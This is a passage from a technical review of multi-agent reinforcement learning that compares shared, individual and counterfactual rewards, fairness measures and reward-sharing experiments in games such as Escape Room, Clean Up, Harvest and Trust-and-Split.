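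In the planned test, which covered the three lowest learning rates, the agent that learned from its estimated contribution beat its shared-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons, a result very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.000075). Its best learning rate was twice the best rate for shared reward. At that higher rate, four of the ten shared-reward copies lost more than 5 points of accuracy, but none of the copies trained on estimated contribution did.

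The estimated contribution also beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Random routing helped winner-take-all by removing the bias that the theory predicts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that shared reward becomes too noisy as teams grow, but it doesn't test whether rewarding only the selected agent leads agents to compete for selection. It also measured accuracy rather than effort, so it doesn't show that better credit assignment makes an idle agent work.

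### Removing the Thinker

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use an extra attempt to measure a contribution directly. In their two-agent teams, a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a mathematics problem. Their method, CCPO, also asks the Solver to answer alone:

Thinker's credit = reward with the Thinker − reward without it

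If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 when it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, 0 when it makes no difference, and −1 when it spoils an answer the Solver would have got right. The same calculation doesn't work for the Solver, because the team has no final answer without the Solver. The Solver learns from a mixture of the team's result and the result it gets working alone.

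Li and colleagues argue that giving a redundant Thinker zero credit discourages free-riding. But by their own theory, the Solver's solo reward is only a baseline, so subtracting it leaves the Thinker's average incentive the same as under shared reward. The subtraction may reduce noise, but GRPO already removes some of that noise by comparing attempts at the same problem. CCPO also rescales the credit before training, so the theoretical result may not hold exactly in practice.

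With GRPO, CCPO scored higher than shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On the other tests, it scored higher in nine comparisons and lower in five. The largest differences were on AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, where CCPO scored 15 points higher with one model and 12.5 points lower with another.

Li and colleagues also tried a related training algorithm, GSPO, with two single-model teams and one team that combined different models. CCPO did better than shared reward in seven of these comparisons, worse in five and the same in three. It scored lower on MATH500 for two of the three teams. Another method in the paper, which adjusts the shared reward using the agents' ratings of themselves and each other, also had mixed results.

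Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than shared-reward training because of the extra attempts. The scores suggest that measuring the Thinker's contribution sometimes helps, but they aren't enough to show a reliable advantage.

Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker from three CCPO-trained teams at test time. MATH500 scores fell by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points, so these Thinkers contributed modestly. Without the same test on teams trained with shared reward, it isn't clear whether CCPO had made them contribute more.

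### Large organisations without individual credit

Other researchers have trained much larger teams without estimating each agent's contribution. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes an organisation in which a "CEO" agent can hire up to eight specialists. All of them are copies of one 120-billion-parameter model. They share files, post on a message board and can read one another's work. Every token they write gets the same advantage, based on the organisation's total reward.

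Zarov and colleagues trained the model on tasks from 147 environments, with time limits that gave agents a reason to work in parallel. They used large batches to reduce noise, starting with 200 groups of 16 attempts per update. Over 200 updates, the average score on 16 tests, across organisations of different sizes, rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

After training, the eight-specialist organisation beat a single agent on 12 of those 16 tests and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. On a difficult test of mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. But much of this gain came from using more computation. A single agent made to write as much text recovered about four fifths of the gain on the tests where the organisation had an advantage. Eight agents that worked separately and had another copy of the model choose among their answers did about as well on average. The organisation's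 main advantage was speed, as it took roughly a third as long as the single agent with the same amount of text.

These results show that a team can improve when every member gets the same advantage, but not that every member contributed. Training penalised organisations for hiring fewer agents than their budget allowed, which ensured that the agents existed but not that they were useful. Zarov and colleagues compared how active different roles were and found, for example, that lead engineers in software teams made twice as many productive tool calls as other specialists. However, an active agent may still add nothing to the final score.

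Comparing organisations of different sizes better shows whether the extra agents helped. On the proof test, organisations with two specialists scored 43.7%, those with four 45.2% and those with eight 39.0%. On a test of computer tasks, the eight-specialist organisation scored 41.6%, below the single agent's 48.3%. Beyond a certain size, additional agents seem to have been redundant or to have hindered the others on these tests.

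### Teams that learn to share what they know

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) measured one form of idleness directly. In one of their tasks, each of four agents holds a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four in order. Agents can message each other at any time. Success earns up to 1, with at most 0.25 deducted for the tokens the whole team used. The deduction applies to the whole team, so no agent can avoid it by leaving the messages to others.

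Early in training, about half of the teams had at least one agent that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% had settled on an efficient exchange in which every agent broadcast its number exactly once. The teams solved 93% of new problems, even though training gave no individual credit for sending a message.

When each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself, success fell to 13%. Agents increasingly waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending theirs. Sending a number helped only the others, so Jha and colleagues compare the situation to a public-goods game. In this case, individual rewards led to free-riding and a shared reward stopped it.

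Individual rewards did no such harm in another task, where the agents searched copies of the same maze and the team succeeded as soon as one of them found the exit. Agents with individual rewards did about as well as those with a shared reward, because each could use its teammates' reports to find the exit itself. Without messages, the shared-reward teams' success rate fell by 19 percentage points.

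The exchange of numbers still worked in teams somewhat larger than those in training, but all methods struggled with sixteen agents. Jha and colleagues used small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each version only once.

The s³ results also weaken the idea that dividing by conversation length is enough to make agents lazy. s³ divides each team's update by the number of tokens the team wrote, much as ReMA divides by the number of turns, yet its agents learned to communicate. One likely reason is that a team fails the number task if even one agent stays silent. In ReMA, the planner can often solve the problem alone, leaving the reasoner little to add. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

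### When every agent is the same model

ReMA, Avalon-M1 and s³ all use one set of weights for every agent in a team. When the agents also share a reward, training adjusts that one model to raise the team's reward, so an agent can't fall permanently behind a teammate that learns faster. This is probably why sharing weights eliminated lazy agents in Sunehag and colleagues' Fetch task, where both agents had the same job.

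An agent can stop working even when it shares weights with its teammates, because the same model can behave differently in different roles. ReMA's reasoner had the same weights as its planner, so it didn't fall silent for lack of ability. The model had learned to do the work when instructed to act as the planner but not when instructed to act as the reasoner.

Sharing weights doesn't remove a conflict between individual rewards either. In the version of s³ with individual rewards, each agent's messages still got credit only for that agent's own success, so the shared model learned to wait for others. Because every agent used that model and none had a special role, the agents tended to wait for one another and the team failed, rather than one agent free-riding on the other three.

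A shared reward can also lead an agent to accept a loss, as when the lever agent in Escape Room gives up 1 so that its teammate can earn 10. Group rewards may have taught some agents in large groups to give up their own scores for the group in this way, but this is a conjecture. Confirming it for a particular system would require evidence about how its agents were trained and a comparison with similar agents trained on individual rewards.

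## Why the largest total can leave one agent with nearly everything

When two agents share rewards fully, both learn from the sum r₁ + r₂. The sum is 10 whether one agent earns all 10 or each earns 5. Moving a point from one agent to the other leaves both learning rewards unchanged, so training does not tend to correct a lopsided division. If an even division lowers the total at all, training pushes the agents away from it. For example, returns of −1 and 10 add up to 9, while returns of 4 and 4 add up to 8, so fully sharing agents get a higher learning reward from the uneven outcome.

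With partial sharing, each agent cares how the reward is divided but gives its own reward more weight. The agent that takes the loss values the uneven outcome at −1 + 10w and the even one at 4 + 4w, where w is the sharing weight, so it prefers the uneven outcome only if w is above 5/6. Its partner values the two outcomes at 10 − w and 4 + 4w, and prefers the uneven one at every weight from 0 to 1. Both agents therefore prefer the uneven outcome when w is between 5/6 and 1.

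### How identical agents settle into fixed roles

The sum's indifference explains why a lopsided division can last, but not how two identical agents arrive at one. A calculation for two-agent Escape Room shows how a small accident early in training can decide the roles. Suppose that each agent goes either to the lever or to the door, and that agent 1 pulls the lever with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. The team earns 9 if exactly one agent pulls, −2 if both pull and 0 if both go to the door. Its expected reward is

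J = 9p(1 − q) + 9q(1 − p) − 2pq = 9p + 9q − 20pq

J changes at a rate of 9 − 20q as agent 1 pulls more often, and at a rate of 9 − 20p as agent 2 does. Each agent therefore learns to pull more if its partner pulls less than 45% of the time, and less if its partner pulls more than that.

Suppose chance has brought the agents to p = 0.50 and q = 0.40. The rate is +1 for agent 1 and −1 for agent 2, so agent 1 learns to pull more and agent 2 learns to pull less. The widening gap strengthens both tendencies until agent 1 always pulls and agent 2 always takes the door. If agent 2 had been slightly ahead, the roles would be reversed.

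Once the roles are fixed, neither agent can gain by switching alone. If agent 1 tries the door while agent 2 is there, the total falls from 9 to 0. If agent 2 tries the lever while agent 1 is pulling it, the total falls to −2. The two would have to switch in the same step, and the total would still be only 9.

Splitting the work at random lowers the total. If both agents pull equally often and choose independently, they do best when each pulls 45% of the time, which gives the pair 4.05 on average. Taking turns would give them the full 9, but they would need some way of knowing whose turn it was.

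In longer games, lack of practice can make the roles even harder to change, because swapping them lowers the total until both agents have learned their new jobs. Lack of practice can keep a lazy agent idle in much the same way.

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, found fixed roles of this kind in a chase where all pursuers received the same reward for every capture. One pursuer made most of the solo captures, and its role emerged during training. The shared reward was still useful, because pursuers with individual rewards didn't learn to coordinate, according to *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023).

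Both works use *equivariant* policies to prevent specialisation. If two agents swap places under such a policy, their actions swap too, so no agent can keep a role of its own. According to *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, this fairness doesn't reduce the total reward when the agents are highly skilled, but reduces it more as their skill falls.

### Measures of the division

Several measures distinguish divisions that have similar totals. The *lowest return* is simply what the worst-off agent earns. Nash welfare also takes the other agents' returns into account. Mohamed and colleagues calculate it as

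NW = [(1 + R₁)(1 + R₂) … (1 + R_n)]^(1/n) − 1

where R_i is agent i's individual return and any negative return counts as zero. If all returns are equal, Nash welfare is equal to the average return. Otherwise it is lower.

The *Gini index* measures only inequality, through the differences between all pairs of agents:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2n Σ_i R_i)

| Individual returns | Sum | Lowest return | Nash welfare | Gini index |
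|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 and −1 | 9 | −1 | 2.3 | 0.61 |

If no agent's reward is negative, the highest possible Gini index for n agents is (n − 1)/n, not 1. That is 0.5 for two agents and 0.8 for five. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) rescales the index so that its equality score is 0 when one agent gets everything, whatever the size of the team. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the unscaled index from 1, so a 10–0 split between two agents scores 0.5.

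Negative returns make the Gini index unreliable. In the last row, it exceeds its supposed maximum for two agents. For returns of 10 and −9, it would be 9.5, because the large difference is divided by a total of only 1. If the returns summed to zero, it would be undefined. This matters in games with punishment beams, where some agents can end an episode with returns well below zero.

Nash welfare has a different weakness, which is that the score depends on the units. This is a side effect of the 1 in the formula, which keeps one agent's zero from reducing the whole score to zero. A 10–0 split scores 46% as much as an even division of the same total, while a 100–0 split scores only 18%. In Escape Room, Mohamed and colleagues also add 5 to every return before the calculation, because agents at the lever have negative returns. A five-agent team that does nothing then scores 5. A team that earns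 the maximum of 17 with fixed roles scores 6.96, and one that divided the 17 evenly would score 8.4.

Returns also don't show who did the work. In Clean Up, a researcher can compare each agent's share of the cleaning with its share of the apples. If five agents shared the cleaning equally, any two of them would do 40% of it.

### How averages can hide a split

Researchers usually repeat an experiment several times and average the results, which can hide a lopsided division. Suppose agent A earns 10 and agent B earns nothing in one run, and the reverse happens in the next. Each agent averages 5, although neither run divided the reward evenly.

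Mohamed and colleagues avoid this by ranking the agents by return within each run, then averaging the returns at each rank across runs. In the example, this gives 10 and 0. Ranking has a smaller bias in the other direction, because it counts differences due to luck as inequality. If two equally successful agents earn 6 and 4 in one run and 4 and 6 in the next, the ranked averages are 6 and 4 instead of 5 and 5. Averaging each agent's return over many episodes before ranking reduces this bias.

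Averaging over episodes is also the only way to recognise turn-taking. In two-agent Escape Room, the lowest return in a successful episode is always −1, whether or not the agents take turns. Averaging each agent's return over many episodes of the same run before taking the lowest gives 4.5 for a pair that alternates and −1 for a pair with fixed roles. Mohamed and colleagues use this method.

### Eaters and cleaners

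Their five-agent Clean Up experiments give the most detailed evidence that a high total can come with a lopsided division. Agents in these experiments don't learn from one pooled team reward. Each keeps a separate running sum of every other agent's rewards,

e_j(t) = d · e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

where d is a number below 1. In the simplest version, which Mohamed and colleagues describe as pure benevolence, the agent adds a multiple of the others' average running sum to its own reward. An apple that another agent eats counts immediately and continues to count, less and less, at later steps. If d were 0.95, one apple would eventually add about 20 to its eater's running sum in total. The multiple is therefore not comparable with the sharing weight w, and a small value can mean a lot of sharing. But because the term is an average, it still doesn't matter to an agent which of its teammates gets the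 apples.

Some agents received their teammates' true rewards. The rest estimated those rewards by learning to predict their own and applying the same prediction method to what they saw their teammates do. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| What the agents learned from | Total apples | Poorest agent's apples | Nash welfare | Cleaning done by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewards only | 248 | 5 | 37 | Not given |
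| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 | 96% |
| Benevolence, estimates used in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 | 89% |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 | At least 71% |
| Inequity aversion, estimates plus expected future reward | 1,353 | 252 | 270 | 51% |

Benevolent agents with true rewards collected about six times as many apples as selfish ones, but their poorest agent got none of the increase. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Roles formed early, and in the groups whose poorest agent ended near zero, that agent's return stopped rising within the first two million of five million training steps.

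*Inequity aversion* penalises an agent for earning more or less than the others. With true rewards, an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, although the cleaner would soon have apples to eat. A strong penalty for being ahead made agents stop eating, so Mohamed and colleagues' tuning procedure selected a weak one. In the last row of the table, each agent also considered what it would expect to earn in the other's position. This made the cleaner seem less far behind, so eating brought a smaller penalty.

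These agents shared both the apples and the work fairly evenly. They collected about 12% fewer apples than the most productive group (1,353 ± 93 compared with 1,530 ± 289), but this difference is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap. It is much clearer that the poorest agent did better, with 252 apples instead of none.

The cost was larger in groups of other sizes.

| Number of agents | Total, benevolence with true rewards | Poorest agent | Total, inequity aversion with expected future reward | Poorest agent | Reduction in total |
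|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010 | 0 | 664 | 160 | 34% |
| 5 | 1,530 | 0 | 1,353 | 252 | 12% |
| 7 | 2,609 | 0 | 1,006 | 100 | 61% |

In the most productive seven-agent groups, two agents earned nothing and the other five averaged between 401 and 568 apples each. The more equal seven-agent groups used settings that Mohamed and colleagues had chosen for Nash welfare rather than total reward, which may partly explain why these groups produced less. Still, the five-agent result is a favourable case and doesn't show how much output groups generally lose by sharing the work.

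The even division also depended on what the agents could see. With a view of only 15 by 15 squares, five inequity-averse agents without memory collected nothing. The expected-future-reward term caused this, because each agent was judging the others' positions from images of unfamiliar parts of the map. Agents with true rewards also collected nothing when Mohamed and colleagues added the same term.

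Estimating rewards didn't by itself make the division more equal. Benevolent agents that added estimated rewards to their learning reward collected 1,512 apples and again left their poorest agent with none. When the agents instead used the estimates in the policy update, the poorest agent got 83 apples. The versions also differed in their tuned settings, so the experiments don't isolate why the poorest agent got more.

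Tuning can add a bias towards unequal outcomes, because a designer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest total again ignores how that total is divided. In every group size, Mohamed and colleagues' search picked agents with true rewards when it selected for the highest total, and agents with estimated rewards when it selected for the highest Nash welfare. But selecting for welfare did not guarantee that every agent got a share. One setting chosen this way, based on three trial runs, produced 1,710 apples in the eight final runs and left the poorest agent with nothing.

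Jaques and colleagues had found a similar split with a different algorithm and a more direct form of sharing. Each of five agents added η times the sum of its teammates' rewards to its own, so η is the same as the sharing weight w. The researchers tried values of η from 0 to 2, and 0.85 gave the highest total. Across all the settings they tried in Clean Up, no solution with a total above 20 gave every agent a return above zero.

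If one agent gets more reward from an apple than another, the total is higher when the first agent eats it. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by giving two of the five agents a reward of 2 for each apple instead of 1. Those two ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much. No version of the agents reliably left the apples to them, so the agents did not find the division that would have maximised the total.

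### Whether sharing causes the split

A split between a cleaner and a free-rider can also appear when agents don't share rewards. Wei and colleagues (conference date 2022, online July 2026) tested this with two agents in a version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts failed. In one group, each agent learned only from its own rewards. In the other, each learned from the average of both agents' rewards. The researchers classed an agent as a cleaner if it made at least 50 cleaning actions per episode.

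In all ten runs with each kind of reward, one agent cleaned and the other free-rode. The result was the same when every cleaning attempt worked. With two agents, a selfish agent may have enough reason to clean, because otherwise no apples grow and it has nothing to eat.

Sharing did change how the agents divided the apples. The amounts below are calculated from Wei and colleagues' average totals and equality scores, so the last two columns are approximate.

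| Learning reward | Total per episode | Richer agent | Poorer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Average of both rewards | 180 | 175 | 5 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 310 | 191 | 119 |

With the average reward, the total rose by half, while the poorer agent's return fell from about 20 to 5. A likely explanation is that a selfish cleaner earns nothing unless it stops to eat, whereas a cleaner with a shared reward is also rewarded for the apples its partner eats. It can then stay at the river, where its work raises the total most. In this experiment, the roles also appeared without sharing, but sharing made them more unequal.

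The last row uses a formula that replaces the sum:

u = [αR_self^ρ + (1 − α)R_other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R_self and R_other are future returns, and α is the weight on the agent's own return. When ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of ρ penalise unequal returns. For example, with equal weights and ρ = 0.5, a 10–0 split is worth 2.5 and a 5–5 split is worth 5.

Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so each agent gave its partner's return more than twice the weight of its own. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. When every cleaning attempt worked, both cleaned in six of ten. With α still at 0.3, lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 made the agents' returns and shares of the work more equal without significantly changing how much they cleaned in total. This is fairly direct evidence that the inequality came partly from adding the returns, and not just from giving weight to the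 partner's return.

The more equal pair was also more productive. When only one agent worked at the river, each cleaning action produced fewer apples. Wei and colleagues report that output per unit of cleaning was about 38% lower with the average reward than with their formula. An even division therefore does not have to reduce the total, although they had tuned α and ρ for their own method.

### When more sharing produces too many cleaners

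Full sharing can also give a team the wrong number of workers in each role. Radke and colleagues saw this when they varied an agent's "credo", their name for the weights it puts on its own reward, its team's and the whole population's. Six agents played Clean Up in three teams of two. The table compares four credos, and the numbers of cleaners and apples come from one typical run of each.

| Weight on self, team, population | Full-time cleaners | Main apple pickers | Apples per picker | Average reward per agent |
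|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (full sharing) | 4 | 2 | Over 700 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 2 | 4 | About 600 | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | Fewer than 2 | 4 | Just over 400 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 2 | 4 | About 600 | 299.4 |

With full sharing, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples. According to Radke and colleagues, each cleaner received so much reward from the pickers that it never learned to pick apples itself. When an agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, it got more credit for eating an apple than a teammate did. Two of the four cleaners became pickers, and the average reward rose by 33%.

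In the last two rows, more sharing helped. When agents put 0.4 of the weight on their own reward and 0.6 on their team's, only one team divided the work between a cleaner and a picker. One agent in another team cleaned some of the time but also tried to free-ride on the first team's cleaning. Raising the team's weight to 0.8 gave two teams a full-time cleaner each, and the average reward rose by 20%. A cleaner needs enough of its teammate's reward to stay at the river, but if it shares in everyone's reward, it may stay there even when another picker would help the group more.

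Radke and colleagues also calculated an equality score, but from learning rewards rather than individual ones. Full sharing gets a perfect score by definition, since every agent learns from the same number. But if the cleaners ate no apples, individual rewards were less equal under full sharing. The typical full-sharing run would then have a Gini index of about 0.67, compared with about 0.33 for the run with a small weight on self.

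### Fewer eaters, more apples

In Commons Harvest, an agent can raise the total by not eating, so a large total can be divided even more unequally than in Clean Up.

In Mohamed and colleagues' seven-agent experiments, selfish agents collected 211 apples in total, and the poorest got 28. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657, but one agent ate about 560 of them. The other six shared about 97, or 16 each on average, and the poorest got less than one. The total tripled, but most agents were worse off than in the selfish group. Nash welfare was 5.6 for the benevolent agents, compared with 30.1 for the selfish ones.

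Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update collected 416 apples, but the poorest agent got only 8.5, and Nash welfare was 35.9. They divided the apples more evenly than the agents with true rewards, but the poorest agent still got less than it would have in a selfish group. The highest Nash welfare, 42.0, came from a control group whose agents ignored one another and only rescaled their own rewards. That group collected 302 apples, and its poorest agent got 31. High Nash welfare in this game is therefore not evidence that agents take each other's outcomes into account.

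Jaques and colleagues encountered the same property of the game when one agent failed to learn to collect apples at all in some of their Harvest runs. The total was very high in these runs because the remaining agents had one fewer competitor and could harvest more sustainably. The researchers called this a spurious solution and excluded every such run from their results, as they say earlier researchers had done.

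Excluding these runs makes sense if the aim is to compare how well different methods teach agents to cooperate. But they are also the runs that show most clearly why the total is a poor measure of cooperation in this game. Jaques and colleagues don't link the failures to shared rewards in particular, so the excluded runs are evidence about the measure, not about why an agent ends up without reward.

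As an alternative, they multiplied the total by 1 minus the Gini index. This reduces the advantage of an unequal run but may not eliminate it. Suppose four agents collect 250 apples each and a fifth collects none. The total is 1,000 and the Gini index is 0.2, so the adjusted score is 800. If all five collect 150 apples each, the adjusted score is only 750.

A monopoly isn't inevitable in Harvest. In Wei and colleagues' two-agent version, the equality score, where 1 is a perfectly even division, was 0.88 with the average reward and 0.99 with selfish rewards. But they trained each method with only one random seed, and two agents may compete less for apples than seven do.

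### Taking turns at the lever

In every successful episode of Escape Room, at least one agent has to take a loss, so agents can share the losses only by taking turns. None of Mohamed and colleagues' ordinary agents took turns. In the successful five-agent groups, the same two agents got 10 each time and the other three got −1. The roles separated within the first 150,000 of 500,000 training steps.

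To encourage turn-taking, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a *standing ledger*, a running average of what every agent has earned in past episodes. An agent that has earned more than the others gets less credit for further gains. It learns from

r_i − κ · ahead_i · max(r_i, 0)

where ahead_i measures how far agent i is ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1, and κ sets the strength of the reduction. If two agents have averaged 10 and −1, their formula gives the richer one an ahead_i of 0.5. With κ = 1, its next reward of 10 at the door counts as only 5. If the averages are level, the reward counts in full.

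The ledger has to start late, because when Mohamed and colleagues applied it from the beginning of training, it penalised the first agent that earned anything and prevented cooperation from forming. They therefore turned it on only after some agent had averaged a reward of more than 2 per episode.

With the ledger, inequity-averse agents in the five-agent game shared the lever in all eight runs. The total fell from 17 to 13.1, while the poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.3. Groups of three and seven agents also shared the lever. Across these experiments, the agents reached between 69% and 80% of the best possible total, so sharing the lever meant giving up about a quarter of that total.

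The loss arose because the agents pulled the lever at random rather than in an agreed order. In one five-agent group, each agent pulled at the first step about 35% of the time. If five agents choose independently with that probability, exactly three pull 18% of the time, the same rate Mohamed and colleagues observed. In the other episodes, the door stayed shut or more agents than necessary gave up reward to pull the lever, and the group often had to try again.

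Mohamed and colleagues replaced the agents' private, estimated ledgers with one shared ledger of true returns. In a separate test, they let each agent see its own standing when it chose an action. Neither change recovered the lost quarter. The agents could tell who had contributed in the past, but they had no way to agree on who would contribute next.

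## How differences between learners let one exploit the other

When identical agents settle into fixed roles, it is random which of them takes the loss, but differences in what agents care about, what they earn or how they learn can determine which of them takes it.

### When only one agent shares

Suppose that in two-agent Escape Room, agent A learns from r_A + r_B and agent B learns from r_B alone.

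| What the agents do | A's learning reward | B's learning reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pulls the lever, B goes to the door | 9 | 10 |
| A goes to the door, B pulls the lever | 9 | −1 |
| Both pull the lever | −2 | −1 |
| Both go to the door | 0 | 0 |

Pulling the lever always reduces B's reward by 1 with no gain in return, so B learns not to pull. A gets a learning reward of 9 whichever of them pulls, so A pulls because B doesn't. A's individual reward is then −1 in every episode, and B's is 10.

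A also has no way to make B take a turn. If A stayed away from the lever, B would lose 10, but A's learning reward would fall from 9 to 0, so training would lead A to return to it. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, argue more generally that an altruistic reward can stop an agent from harming others but does not let it restrain a selfish partner.

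A small difference in sharing weights can be enough. An agent pulls for a partner at the door only if its weight is above 0.1, so weights of 0.15 and 0.05 also put the first agent at the lever once the second goes to the door reliably. If both weights are above 0.1, either agent could end up there, but the one with the larger weight is more likely to. When the only choices are the lever and the door, an agent with weight w learns to pull more if its partner pulls less often than

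(10w − 1) / (10 + 10w)

This is 45% for a weight of 1 and about 27% for a weight of 0.5. If both agents start by pulling a third of the time, the first learns to pull more and the second to pull less.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) provides an experimental example. In its game Trust-and-Split, two language models divide ten coins each round. Each model gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand. Coins are worth 10 each to the model with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The models exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

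The pair earns the most when the model with the winning hand takes all ten coins, and each model then averages 50 per round. If both always claim all ten, each averages 27.5. Piche and colleagues trained some copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on their own rewards and others on the sum of both players' rewards, then paired them.

| Pair | First model | Second model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
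| Own reward and own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Summed reward and summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Summed reward and own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |

Replacing one selfish model with a sharing one raised the total by about a quarter, but the sharing model earned 36% less than the selfish model it replaced.

The models in the mixed pair had trained separately, so they had no chance to adapt to each other. More training could reduce the sharing model's loss but wouldn't eliminate it. Against an opponent that always claims everything, a model that learns from the sum does best by claiming all the coins when they are worth 10 to it and none when they are worth 1. It would then average 25, still less than 27.5.

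### When a selfish partner has a reason to follow

One-sided concern reduces an agent's payoff less if its partner gains by cooperating in return. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied this in *stag hunts*, where two agents each choose whether to hunt a stag or forage. In their basic version, each agent earns 2 if both hunt, and an agent that forages always earns 1. An agent that hunts alone gets a lower payoff g, which they varied.

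When g is −4, a selfish agent does better by hunting only if it expects its partner to hunt at least 83% of the time. For a fully prosocial agent, which weighs both rewards equally, the threshold is 42%. If the prosocial agent forages while its partner hunts, it counts the partner's loss as well as its own gain, so foraging is less attractive.

Once the prosocial agent hunts regularly, its selfish partner earns 2 by joining and only 1 by foraging. But until the partner joins, the prosocial agent loses 4 each time it hunts, and it may stop hunting before that happens. The outcome depends on how quickly each agent learns.

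Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either agent more prosocial widens the range of starting expectations that lead both to hunt. If one agent cares enough about the other's reward, joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome. For the payoffs above, however, this requires the agent to ignore its own reward entirely. In their experiments with policy-gradient agents, one fully prosocial agent worked almost as well as two, but didn't always lead the pair to hunt.

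A single prosocial agent had less influence in some larger groups. It made little difference when every agent played against every other. But when five agents formed a star, with one in the centre playing against each of the others, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five hunted. In another game, where the agent that made the least effort determined how much everyone received, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

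The result also depended on how easily agents could discover cooperation by accident. In one grid game, a young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. One prosocial agent helped in this game because agents moving at random often picked mature plants, and when one agent learned to wait for the plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait too.

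Making only one agent prosocial helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt, where the stag moved towards the nearest agent. Early in training, even a prosocial agent often met the stag alone, lost points and learned to avoid it. Two prosocial agents did better because each also had a reason to protect its partner from that loss.

In both grid games, a selfish agent gains by cooperating with a cooperative partner. But in Escape Room, when its partner is at the lever, a selfish agent always does best by taking the door. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be open to exploitation in social dilemmas. They also advise playing selfishly with a partner that can't adapt, because an agent that keeps hunting while its partner always forages loses every time.

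### Unequal rewards for the same behaviour

Agents can also get different rewards for the same behaviour, which makes it hard to judge from their rewards who is cooperating. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Fairness over Equality* with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two suspects either cooperate with each other or defect. One suspect, agent j, has a previous conviction that adds five years to its sentence whatever the two choose. Each suspect's reward is the negative of its years in prison.

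| Agent i | Agent j | i's reward | j's reward | Gap | i's position in its own range | j's position in its own range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1 | −6 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3 | −5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | −8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | −2 | −7 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two rewards are closest when i cooperates and j defects, so a method that penalises unequal rewards favours the outcome in which j exploits i. The last two columns rescale each agent's reward so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. On this scale, the two agents do equally well when both cooperate.

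Demir and colleagues tested inequity aversion and *social value orientation*, two methods that compare agents' recent rewards. The second expresses the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own as an angle, and penalises the agent for departing from a target angle. They used a target of 45 degrees, at which the agent's reward equals the others' average.

They made three corrections. First, they replaced each agent's recent reward e_i with its position in the range that the agent had experienced so far:

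ê_i = (e_i − e_i^min) / (e_i^max − e_i^min)

Second, they gave each agent its own multiplier for the fairness penalty, so a designer can hold more influential agents to a stricter standard. Third, they removed the need to know everyone's rewards at all times. An agent learns another's position when it can see that agent, and otherwise copies the latest estimate from an agent it can see.

They trained Q-learning agents in Coins and in a ten-agent version of Commons Harvest. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent each earn 1 for any coin they take, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. In some tests, half the agents earned 0.5 per item and the other half 1.5, with the penalties in Coins scaled to match. In other tests, the agents' actions had different effects.

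| Difference between the agents | Selfish agents | Original fairness methods | Corrected methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: low and high rewards | Both took any coin, and the average return fell to zero | Inequity aversion helped somewhat, but less with the high-reward agent | With inequity aversion, both took only their own coins |
| Harvest: low and high rewards | Low-reward agents fired at others more | Low-reward agents stopped moving or targeted high-reward agents | Both types cooperated, and neither was a particular target |
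| Coins: taking the other's coin makes only one's own colour appear for 25 steps | The agent with this ability earned less than the other | Cooperation improved | Cooperation improved faster |
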